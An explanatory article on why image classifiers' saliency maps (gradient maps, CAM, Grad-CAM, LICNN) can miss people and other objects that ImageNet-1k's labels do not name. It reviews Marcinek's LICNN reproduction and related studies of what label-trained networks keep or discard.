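# Why classifier saliency maps can miss people and other objects that the training labels do not name

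## How a classifier's saliency map is made, and which people ImageNet names

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, called its label set. A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to the classifier's output. A person can overlay the map on the picture as a heat map to check whether the classifier relied on the dog or the background when it labeled the picture "husky".

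Researchers soon also used these maps to find objects. In 2020 Filip Marcinek reported that maps from an ImageNet classifier missed people standing in the foreground, and suggested that the cause was the lack of a "person" class. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and the list of 1,000 classes that most networks learn from it has no general class for people. Whether this explains why the maps missed people depends on how the maps are made and what the list does name.

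### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers in this debate are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers made up of units. Each unit applies one small filter at every position of its input and outputs a map of where one visual pattern occurs. Units in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger things such as an ear or a wheel. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the filters until the network's outputs match the labels. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network, each unit's map has only 14 by 14 positions.

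The network then has to turn these response maps into one number per class. In the simplest design it adds up each unit's responses over all positions, multiplies the total by a weight that belongs to the class in question, and sums the products over all units. The result is the class score, or logit. A network with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 scores from the same units, with a different set of weights for each. A last function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

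$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{d}\exp(S_d)}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, $P_c$ its probability, and $d$ runs over every class in the list. The probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, which leaves no room for "none of these". Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has an example: a VGG network trained on ImageNet gave a photograph of an octopus, an animal missing from the 1,000 classes, a 70% probability of being an eel.

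### Three formulas for the map

A saliency map is made for one chosen class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its version as a way to query a network about "the spatial support of a particular class" in a given image. Choosing a different class can therefore produce a different map of the same image.

Their method, the plain gradient map, starts from an easy case. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network's score is nothing so simple, but in the close neighbourhood of any one picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of each derivative and keep the largest across the colour channels:

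$$M_{ij} = \max_{q}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}}\right|$$

Here $I_{ijq}$ is the value of the picture in row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $q$ (red, green or blue), and $M_{ij}$ is the importance of that pixel to class $c$. A high importance means a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The method uses the score rather than the softmax probability. The paper explains this choice for a related technique, where it notes that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

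Class activation mapping, or CAM, works from the units instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in a network of the simple design above, the class score is a double sum, over units and over positions, and that the order of the two sums does not matter. Summing over the units first leaves one number for each position:

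$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

In this formula, $f_k(x,y)$ is the response of unit $k$ of the last convolutional layer at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that unit for class $c$. Adding up $M_c(x,y)$ over all positions gives the class score exactly (Zhou and colleagues set a small constant term to zero), so the map shows how much each position contributes to the score. If a unit for pointed ears responds with 4 at some position and its weight for "husky" is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the map there. A unit that responds with 6 but has a weight of 0 contributes nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part, while the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

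CAM needs a network in which the pooled responses feed straight into the class scores. To get one, Zhou and colleagues removed layers from existing networks and trained them further, in most cases at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, lifted the restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad G_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k}\alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

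As in CAM, $f_k(x,y)$ is the response of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The class score before softmax is $S_c$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in the unit's response. $G_c$ is the finished map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On a CAM-type network, the weights match CAM's up to a constant factor, so Grad-CAM generalises CAM.

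The purpose of the ReLU step is relevant to why saliency maps can miss people. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that regions with negative values probably belong to other categories in the image, and they found that without the step their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. They wanted a map that separates a cat from the dog beside it. They criticized pixel-level gradient methods for failing to do this, because the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. Their example uses Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient. A gradient map is by definition about one class, but the choice of class may have little visible effect on it.

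Masking methods cover part of an image and measure how the classifier's output changes, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A large drop in the score marks the covered part as important, but the network has to run again for every patch.

### The two meanings of "saliency"

All these maps measure saliency in the sense of importance to a model's output. In an older sense, saliency means prominence to a human viewer, and a separate branch of computer vision studies that. Salient object detection marks the objects that people would find most prominent in a picture, while other networks, called saliency predictors, predict where people will look. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) treats saliency predictors as a different kind of network from ImageNet classifiers, and says that researchers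 had many tools for inspecting classifiers but had so far learned little from them about how saliency predictors work inside.

What people notice in a picture does not depend on a list of classes, or even on an object's size. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and marked as "dominant" any object that a person notices at once. They marked a small hockey puck as dominant, but not a doormat that takes up most of its picture. The original label usually comes from the search query used to find the photograph, and Volkov and colleagues report that it often does not match the visually dominant object.

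Researchers used the first kind of saliency to find the second mostly because it required less labelling. A program that learns to locate objects from examples needs someone to draw boxes or outlines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how one worker draws a box, a second checks it, and a third checks that every object of the class has one. By 2012 the organisers had boxes for 523,966 of some 1.28 million training images, and only for the one class in each image's label. A classifier's saliency map needs only the labels. Simonyan and colleagues stressed this point, turned their maps into boxes with a standard colour-segmentation program, and entered the 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but it was lower than the 50.0% of their own entry the year before, which had learned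 from boxes. CAM came closer to box-trained systems, with an error rate of 37.1% against 34.2% for AlexNet, an earlier network with full box training.

Those contests scored the location of the object that the label names. Using a classifier to find whatever a person would notice requires the further assumption that the classifier has a class for it. LICNN, the 2018 method at the centre of the dispute over people, relied on a classifier in this way. The assumption will often hold for ImageNet's own pictures, because the labelled object tends to be large. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it covers 35.8% of the image in the average class. The assumption looks much weaker for a photograph of a person, as the class list shows.

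### Which people the labels name

Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that practitioners who describe a model as "trained on ImageNet" usually mean the 2012 classification benchmark. This benchmark, now commonly called ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has exactly one label, however many things it shows.

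The organisers drew the first version of the list at random from the categories ImageNet had at the time, then removed the obscure ones. Later they dropped some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list has not changed since and includes 120 breeds. Hardt and Recht find the motive for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear", and there may not be much of one, since the first version was drawn at random.

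ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific, and the organisers allowed no class that stands above another in that hierarchy. The list therefore has no class "dog", because it includes individual breeds, and it could not have included "person" alongside "scuba diver". Its 120 breeds cover most dogs in photographs at least roughly, but *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) identifies only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Anyone else in a picture is an unlabelled object, meaning that no class in the label set covers them. The same challenge also ran a separate detection task with 200 broader classes, including "person".

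People still appear in the pictures, sitting on the chairs, walking the dogs and drinking the beer that the labels name, and 17% of the images contain at least one face. Workers were shown a batch of candidate photographs for one target category and told to select every photograph that contained the target, regardless of clutter or anything else in view. A picture of a barber chair with a man in front of it could therefore be included, but the man did not add a second label.

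Correcting the labels without adding classes to the list would still leave out people and objects that have no class. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the validation images need more than one label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from the list. Their corrections name many more objects, but only ones on the list. In one example, a woman on a beach wears a bikini and a sun hat. The original label was "sunscreen", and the corrected labels are "sunscreen" and "bikini", so the woman and her hat are still unlabeled.

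### The "person" branch of the larger ImageNet

The full ImageNet, from which the 1,000 classes come, did have labels for people, and in large numbers. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, counted 2,832 categories under "person", with roughly 8.3% of the 14.2 million images. They judged 1,593 of these categories unsafe, either because the term was offensive or because its use on a stranger's photograph could be. Of the remaining 1,239, they considered only 158 to be visual, meaning that a photograph could show whether the label applied. (Nobody can tell a philanthropist by sight.)

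ImageNet's maintainers had already closed downloads of the full collection in January 2019, apart from the 1,000-class subset, while they worked on the problem. That September, The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that they were removing the images in the unsafe categories, after Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford's art project ImageNet Roulette drew public attention to the labels. The revised dataset came out in 2021. ImageNet's announcement (2021) puts the number of removed categories at 2,702, but *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that the person branch shrank from 2,832 categories to 158, a loss of 2,674. The second figure is more credible because it matches the fall in the total from 21,841 classes to 19,167, which the release's description on the data-sharing site Hugging Face confirms.

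The maintainers pruned the branch of person labels rather than deleting it, and they left ImageNet-1k unchanged. The unpruned version also remains in circulation. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 published vision models trained on the full ImageNet and found only one that used the revised release. Readers of an experiment on whether saliency maps miss people therefore need to know which ImageNet the network was trained on. A network trained on the full collection may have had thousands of labels for people, while one trained on ImageNet-1k alone had three.

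### A person whom no class names

If a photograph shows a woman in the foreground with a husky beside her, most viewers would mention the woman first. An ImageNet-1k classifier has a class for the dog, and perhaps for her sunglasses, but none for her. Every saliency map made from its class scores therefore relates to the score for something else, but a user who treats the map as a salient object detector expects it to highlight her.

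That expectation has some basis, because an object can appear in a map without having a class. In Molnar's octopus example, a smoothed version of the gradient map for "eel" highlighted mostly the octopus. But when Zhou and colleagues used the features of an object classifier to recognise human actions, the maps highlighted the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees", and not the people holding them. These are single illustrations, and Molnar emphasises that a saliency map has no ground truth, because there is no independent record of what the network used. A map without the woman might accurately show how the network scored "husky", or it might be faulty.

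The CAM formula narrows down why the person is missing from the map. Perhaps no unit responds to people, so every $f_k$ is close to zero where she stands. Perhaps some units do respond, but their weights $w_k^c$ for the chosen class are zero or negative. Or perhaps her region did raise the class score, but an approximation, a threshold or the coarseness of a 14-by-14 grid removed her from the map.

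## The observation in dispute: saliency maps that skip people in the foreground

Marcinek noticed the missing people while rebuilding LICNN, a method from Cao, Huang and colleagues' *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection* (2018). In lateral inhibition, active neurons suppress their neighbours, which sharpens contrast. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and Cao and colleagues wanted a similar competition between positions to remove the noise. For salient object detection, their method needs only a trained classifier, in this case VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet-1k. It needs no object outlines or further training.

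### How LICNN makes a map

The network first runs an ordinary forward pass on the picture to compute the class scores. A backward pass from one class then gives the derivative of that class's score with respect to the response of every unit at every position. Cao and colleagues call this derivative the contribution weight. LICNN follows the same reasoning as the plain gradient map but applies it to the hidden layers as well as to the pixels.

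Each position in a layer has as many contribution weights as the layer has units. LICNN keeps only the largest, which leaves one number per position, and rescales the resulting map so that its squared values sum to one. It then computes how strongly the surroundings inhibit each position:

$$x^{LI}_{ij} = a\,e^{-\bar{x}_{ij}} + b\sum_{uv} d_{uv}\,e^{-d_{uv}}\max(0,\;x_{uv}-x_{ij})$$

$x_{ij}$ is the value at position $(i,j)$, and $\bar{x}_{ij}$ is the mean of the 7-by-7 square around it. The sum runs over the neighbours in that square, where $x_{uv}$ is a neighbour's value and $d_{uv}$ is its distance divided by 7. Cao and colleagues set $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.9, which they say they chose by intuition. The method keeps a position only if its value is greater than its inhibition.

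The first term is smaller where the whole neighbourhood is strong, so it preserves the inside of an object and removes isolated specks. The second term grows with every stronger neighbour, so it suppresses the background just outside an object's edge. Suppose a position has the value 0.15, the mean of the square around it is 0.05, and only one neighbour is stronger, with a value of 0.35 two positions away. The two terms are then about 0.095 and 0.039, which add up to an inhibition of about 0.134, and the position is kept because 0.15 is larger. A position with the value 0.10 in the same surroundings would be removed because its inhibition would be about 0.143.

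LICNN does this in every layer that follows a convolution, sets all units at the suppressed positions to zero, and runs the picture forward through the network again. For salient object detection, it then adds up the responses of all units at each position, enlarges each layer's map to the size of the picture, and sums the maps. (For a map of one named class, Cao and colleagues instead sum gradients from a second backward pass.) The chosen class therefore determines which positions remain, but the brightness of each remaining position comes from every unit that still responds there, including any that don't matter to the class.

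This procedure produces the map for a single class. To find salient objects without knowing what the picture shows, LICNN repeats it for the classifier's five highest-scoring classes and adds the five maps together. Marcinek found people missing from the resulting top-5 map.

### The claim about objects without a class

Cao and colleagues write that LICNN can locate salient objects "even when the input image does not contain predefined objects", meaning objects from the label set. They reason that a good classifier has learned many local patterns that different objects share. An object without its own class can then appear in the map through parts it shares with labelled objects. For example, ImageNet-1k has no class for giraffes, but it has many other animals with legs, ears and patterned coats. A person might similarly show up through clothes and sunglasses, which have classes.

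The argument requires that some units respond to the shared parts and that those parts contribute enough to one of the top five classes to survive the inhibition. The second condition does not follow from the first. Cao and colleagues argue for the first and rely on their experiments to support the second.

LICNN was tested on four benchmarks for salient object detection, in which people have marked the salient objects by hand. The main measure, the maximum F-measure, combines precision (how much of the area the map marks belongs to the object) with recall (how much of the object the map marks), using the brightness threshold that gives the highest score. A perfect map scores 1.

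| Benchmark | Pictures | LICNN | LICNN without refinement | Inhibition switched off | MDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKU-IS | 4,447 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.510 | 0.861 |
| PASCAL-S | 850 | 0.755 | 0.710 | 0.46 | 0.764 |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.477 | 0.847 |
| DUT-OMRON | 5,168 | 0.677 | 0.613 | 0.360 | 0.694 |

LICNN comes within 0.02 of MDF, a network trained on hand-drawn masks of salient objects, on every benchmark. Part of that performance comes from a separate step, borrowed from an older method, that takes the top-5 map as a first estimate of the foreground and refines it. The inhibition contributes more. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with simple averaging and a threshold, the score on ECSSD was 0.748, compared with 0.831 for LICNN and 0.477 without any suppression.

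These are good results for a classifier trained without object outlines, but they do not test the claim about unlabelled objects. Cao and colleagues give one score per benchmark and do not separate pictures whose salient object has an ImageNet class from those whose salient object has none. A method that missed most people could still score well if enough pictures showed dogs, cars and birds. PASCAL-S would have been a good dataset for checking this, because its pictures come from PASCAL VOC, which labels people.

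A related paper, *Saliency for Free* (2021), also does not report whether its model did worse on objects that have no ImageNet class. Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues added a small branch to an ImageNet classifier, trained it only to help with classification, and compared its output with records of where people looked. They call the results competitive. On MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs, the branch scored 0.723 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.807 for an older hand-designed model and 0.856 for the best network trained on gaze data.

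### The pointing game

Cao and colleagues also tested LICNN on the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised for their own method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The tester names a category present in the picture and makes a map for it. If the map's brightest point falls on an object of that category, the method scores a hit. On the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, LICNN with VGG16 scored a hit 85.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for Excitation Backprop and 69.5% for always pointing at the centre. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other category in view, LICNN scored 70.0% and Excitation Backprop 66.8%.

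These figures are for locating a category that is among the network's labels. Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on the PASCAL VOC training pictures, and "person" is one of that dataset's 20 categories, so a person in the pointing game is a labelled object. The paper also shows separate maps for "dog" and "person". ImageNet-1k has no "person" class, so the "person" map presumably comes from the fine-tuned network too.

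Zhang and colleagues retrained only the output layer of their networks for this game, so all the units below it were still those trained on ImageNet. If saliency maps from such a network can locate people, some of those units must respond to people. But the 80.0% is a mean over all 20 categories, and it could be high even if the result for one category, such as people, were poor.

### Tests with categories left out

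Other researchers have measured how well classifier-based methods other than LICNN find objects from categories missing in training. The most careful test is by Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*. They trained a second network to mask a picture so that classifiers could no longer classify it correctly, and they varied the classifiers during training so that the mask would not depend on any one of them. The trained network needs no class name as input. They then withheld some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from every stage of training and measured how often the network failed to put a box around objects from those classes.

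For one group of 50 classes, the error rate was 35.6% when the network had trained on all classes and 36.7% when it had trained without that group. The gap became clear only when little training data remained. A network trained on just 200 classes had an error rate of 41.3% on those classes and 45.0% to 48.1% on the other groups.

This supports the idea of shared parts, but it is an easier case than the person in the foreground. ImageNet-1k has so many similar classes that most of the withheld ones probably still had close relatives in training, whereas only three classes are of people. The pictures also came from ImageNet, where the withheld object tends to be the main subject, while a person beside a husky competes with an object that the network was trained to name.

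*To be Critical* (Piao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that use a classifier's CAMs as rough training masks for a salient object detector, and gives separate results for giraffes. In one earlier method of this kind, the classifier had learned from a 200-category version of ImageNet that includes aeroplanes but not giraffes. That method reached an F-measure of 0.547 on giraffes and 0.716 on aeroplanes. The gap suggests that the missing label hurt, but the mean absolute error, which averages the difference between map and mask over all pixels, was almost as good for giraffes (0.088) as for aeroplanes (0.079) and better than for the whole test set of five categories (0.104). Giraffes are also thin and hard to outline, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect of the missing label.

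A classifier may contain more information about unlabelled objects than its saliency maps show. *Pixel Objectness* (2017) started from an ImageNet classifier and trained it further on outlines from a small number of categories, all merged into one "object" class. The resulting network could segment objects from thousands of categories whose outlines were not in its training data. The paper attributes this partly to a general notion of an object already present in the classifier. In an example from the paper's later version (2018), the classifier alone responded strongly only to a bear's head, and the network needed the further training to respond strongly to the rest of the bear.

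### Marcinek's reproduction

In *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection* (2020), Marcinek reimplemented LICNN with another copy of VGG16, also trained on ImageNet-1k. Cao and colleagues had not published their test pictures, so Marcinek cropped them from a screenshot of the paper. The new maps located the Dalmatians in those pictures very well, even though the two implementations differ in some details.

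Marcinek also ran a standard check on whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. The check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compares each new map with the original. LICNN's maps changed more and more as more layers were randomised, about as much as those of Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights and are not just outlines that any network would produce, but the check cannot show that they are complete.

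Marcinek quotes the claim about objects outside the label set and replies that it "has not been fully confirmed", because LICNN did not mark people as salient although they were clearly in the foreground. The discussion takes up one paragraph and one figure, which shows a single example. Marcinek suggests that networks trained on ImageNet "just ignore people on the image" because ImageNet has no class for "man" or "people", and expects the problem only in networks of this type.

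Marcinek then concedes much of the original argument, that a network could have learned patterns shared by different objects, including objects from categories that were not in training. Both papers accept that these patterns can show up in the map and make an unlabelled object visible. They differ on whether this is enough to make the method reliable, and Marcinek's example suggests that it is not enough for people.

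It is hard to say more than that from one figure. Marcinek does not report how many pictures with people LICNN processed or in how many it missed someone, and does not name the five classes behind the example. The paper also does not test the proposed cause, for instance by running the same program on a network that has a "person" class. "Ignore" could mean that the network lacks units for people, that the class scores do not use those units, or that the inhibition removed the person.

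The missing class does mean that LICNN cannot produce a "person" map for an ImageNet-1k network, because LICNN has to start its backward pass from one of the network's classes. CAM has the same limit. *Open-World Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2023) points out that CAM cannot be applied to new categories because the network has no learned weights for them.

### A similar report from the same year

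Later replications of LICNN are hard to find, but Cabannes, Kerdreux and Thiry (2020) describe much the same omission in *Diptychs of human and machine perceptions*, an art project that used a different method. They redrew photographs as pairs of mosaics, one with finer tiles where an ImageNet classifier's gradient was large and the other with finer tiles where a person had looked, as measured by an eye tracker they built. In a picture with buildings and palm trees, the viewer looked at a child playing in the foreground, whom the classifier's map missed. In other pictures the viewer looked at faces and especially eyes, which the classifier gave no special weight.

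This makes it less likely that Marcinek's example was a quirk of one program, since the plain gradient map has no inhibition step. But Cabannes and colleagues show only a few pictures, which they chose for visual interest, and they do not count misses either.

They also offer a technical explanation for some of their other pictures. A gradient taken from the most probable class will be large at the edges of that class's object and may be small at the edges of the object from the second most probable class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives an example of how much the choice of class can matter. A classifier gave a photograph of a sundae a 47% probability of being ice cream and 44% of being chocolate sauce, and the maps for the two classes marked visibly different parts of the picture.

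Cabannes and colleagues suggest summing all the output probabilities before taking the gradient. As written, this would fail, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Summing the pre-softmax scores instead would avoid that problem. LICNN's top-5 map also covers more than one class, but people are still missing from it in Marcinek's example. Including more classes helps with an object whose class ranks second, but it does not directly help with an object that has no class in the ranking.

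### The blurring experiment

Marcinek's main aim was to measure how much the background affects classification, and the missing people were a side observation. Marcinek used 7,500 ordinary pictures from ImageNet's validation set and 7,500 "adversarial" ones, unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because classifiers get them wrong. LICNN made a top-5 map for each picture. Marcinek then blurred everything outside the map, at three strengths, and counted how often the correct label was still among the network's top five. In a second version, Marcinek blurred the mapped area and left the rest sharp.

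On the ordinary pictures, accuracy fell as the blur outside the mapped area grew stronger. When the mapped area was fully blurred instead, the network kept about half of its original accuracy. Marcinek takes both results as signs that the background has a significant influence. On the adversarial pictures, blurring the background did not lower accuracy. The strongest blur raised it slightly, but Marcinek considers the change too small to confirm a trend.

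The interpretation of the ordinary pictures assumes, as Marcinek states, that the maps precisely cover the important objects. The missing people contradict this assumption, and the experiment counts whatever the maps miss as background. Suppose a picture labelled "rugby ball" shows a player holding the ball, and the map marks only the ball. Blurring the "background" then blurs the player too. If the network now gets the label wrong, the mistake is attributed to the loss of the background, although the player may have been the clue. When the ball is blurred instead, the player stays sharp, and a correct answer again counts as evidence that the network uses the background. Both versions of the experiment therefore err towards overstating the background's importance. The size of the error depends on how often the maps miss something useful, which nobody measured, but faces are common in ImageNet-1k's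 pictures.

The assumption is even less safe for the adversarial pictures. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) took a random 100 of the same 7,500 pictures and made Grad-CAM maps for the class that another ImageNet network predicted. The network classified only 6 correctly, and in about 70% of the others the map did not overlap the labelled object at all. LICNN is a different method from Grad-CAM, and a map for five classes covers more of a picture than a map for one. Still, if LICNN's maps are at all similar, blurring the area outside them would often have blurred the object and left the distracting background sharp.

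An experiment can avoid this by separating the object from its background without using the classifier's saliency map. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tests how backgrounds affect classification by having networks classify the full picture, the foreground alone and the background alone. It then groups the pictures by which of these three versions the network classifies correctly.

One of Marcinek's adversarial examples also bears on the dispute about unlabelled objects, though Marcinek does not use it that way. The image shows a golden retriever with a taxi, and the network's top five classes were taxi, school bus, minivan, minibus and pickup. The top-5 map, made from these five classes, still marked the dog's head strongly and the taxi only weakly. An object can apparently stand out in the map when it belongs to none of the five classes, as Cao and colleagues would predict. But this network had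 been trained to tell dog breeds apart, so it would have had units for dogs' heads anyway. A person could stand out in the same way only if the network also had units that respond to people.

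## The view that a network trained without the label learns to ignore people

If the missing class is the cause, as Marcinek proposed, the most direct explanation is that the network has no units for people. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the listed classes apart, so on this view the network either never learns patterns that do not help with that or discards them in its later layers.

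Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, hold the strongest form of this view. They argue that networks "lose any information that is not necessary for performing the training task", and call this supervision collapse. They trained a network on 712 ImageNet classes to classify a picture by comparing its features with the average features of each class. For pictures from 130 held-out classes, they looked up the nine pictures with the most similar features. Only 5% of these matches came from the same class. For example, one picture of a screw matched several pictures of buckeyes, which are seeds that look like chestnuts.

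That figure overstates the loss, because the possible matches also included pictures from the training classes. On another set of held-out ImageNet classes, the same kind of network chose the right class about 50% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. A network trained on those classes reached 84%. The first network therefore lacked much, but far from all, of the information about unseen classes.

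### What the training signal rewards

The case for the view starts from how training changes the network's last layer. Most classifiers train on a loss called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write it in terms of the class scores. In the notation used for CAM, this is:

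$$L = -\sum_c t_c S_c + \log\sum_c \exp(S_c), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$$

The target $t_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. $F_k$ is the pooled response of unit $k$, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for each class. Differentiating the loss with respect to one weight gives:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = (P_c - t_c)\,F_k$$

This is the predicted probability minus the target, times the feature. Training moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction.

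Suppose a network has two classes, "husky" and "sofa", and still gives each a probability of 0.5. One of its units responds to people, with a value of 2 whenever someone is in the picture. If a picture of a husky includes a person, the derivative for the unit's "husky" weight is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so the weight rises. If a picture of a sofa includes a person, the derivative is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = 1, so the weight falls by the same amount. When people appear equally often with huskies and sofas, these steps cancel. More generally, the average step is zero if the unit's response is uncorrelated with the prediction error and training has already adjusted the constants $b_c$ so that the average error for each class is zero.

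The layers below get their signal through these same weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial F_k} = \sum_c (P_c - t_c)\,w_k^c$$

If all of the unit's weights are close to zero, almost no training signal reaches the filters that produce its response, so training does little to improve a half-formed person detector. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights that the labels do not reinforce tend to shrink toward zero.

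This explains why a network might never build a person detector, but it gives little reason for it to remove one. A unit whose weights are all zero has no effect on the class scores and so does not raise the cross-entropy. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a trained object classifier. It appends a code for the picture's domain (such as photograph or sketch) to the classifier's features and forces the last layer to ignore the code. The class predictions stay the same, although anyone can now read the domain from the features.

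The cancelling can also fail below the last layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, study a small two-layer network that learns to separate two classes. Some features in their data determine the class, and others, the background features, are independent of it. For a hidden unit that has come to favour one class, the average push towards background feature $j$ is proportional to

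$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,s\,a\,z_j\,\right]$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of the feature in a picture. The sign $s$ is +1 for pictures of the favoured class and −1 for the others, and $a$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. In a purely linear network, $a$ is always 1 and the two classes cancel. With ReLU, an inactive unit passes no gradient, and during training each of these units becomes active almost only for its favoured class. The negative terms then nearly disappear. A unit that is active for huskies would pick up some response to the people in husky pictures, while the people in sofa pictures would leave it unchanged.

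Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in their ReLU network, even with weight decay, and does not happen in the linear one. They also trained a deep network on small photographs padded with red pixels unrelated to the labels, and visualisations of its features showed the added red. So the gradient argument does not rule out some response to people. But a husky unit that responds a little to people is very different from a unit that detects them, and a saliency map made from the husky unit would mostly show the dog.

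### Redrawing pictures from their features

If a network's features contain no information about part of a picture, it should be impossible to reconstruct that part from them. In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct pictures from the features of several versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One version had learned from ImageNet's labels. The others had learned by contrastive training, which needs no labels. In this method, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture and distinguish them from all other pictures.

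For each network, the researchers recorded a picture's features in the last convolutional stage, which has 2,048 units at each of 7 by 7 positions. They then took a separate network that generates an image from fixed noise, and adjusted its weights until the generated image had nearly the same features as the original:

$$\min_\theta\;\big\| f(r_\theta(z_0)) - f(x_0) \big\|$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $f$ the network under study, $z_0$ the noise, and $r_\theta$ the generating network with weights $\theta$. The generating network never compares its output with the original pixels, so what it redraws must come from the features and its own bias towards natural-looking images.

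The features of the contrastive networks produced fairly complete pictures, with objects at the right size and place. Pictures produced from the label-trained network's features were missing large regions. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because those features respond mainly to the parts of an object that best distinguish its class. Their object detection results fit this explanation. After further training on PASCAL VOC, the label-trained network scored 46.2 on average precision and the best contrastive network scored 48.5. The label-trained network also more often drew an inaccurate box around an object it had found.

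These reconstructions are the most vivid evidence for the view, but they are only examples, with no count of how often a region or a person disappeared. A poor reconstruction also does not prove that the information is absent from the features, because the search may have stopped at a bad solution. The search minimises the total distance between two sets of features, so a pattern that contributes little to that total can be missing from the reconstruction but still present in the features.

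*IRIS* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a network's features but has little influence on how similar those features are overall. It tested vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches. In some layers, the orientation of a visual pattern no longer determined which inputs had similar features. A simple linear formula could still recover the orientation from every layer tested, with a score above 0.95 out of 1.

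### Features that are suppressed but still readable

A more sensitive test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features of a frozen network to predict something other than the original labels. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the features contain the information in an easily usable form. A failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case from language models in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

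In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial pictures that each showed one shape with one texture and one colour, in independent combinations. They trained networks to name one of these properties, then probed the upper layers for the other two. Training had suppressed the irrelevant properties without erasing them, since the probes read them less accurately than in an untrained network with random weights but still better than chance.

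The comparison with an untrained network matters because random filters already preserve much of the information in an image. The colour of the shape could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Irrelevant colour may therefore remain decodable after training simply because it was decodable before. A person is a much more complicated pattern, which a random network is unlikely to separate from everything else.

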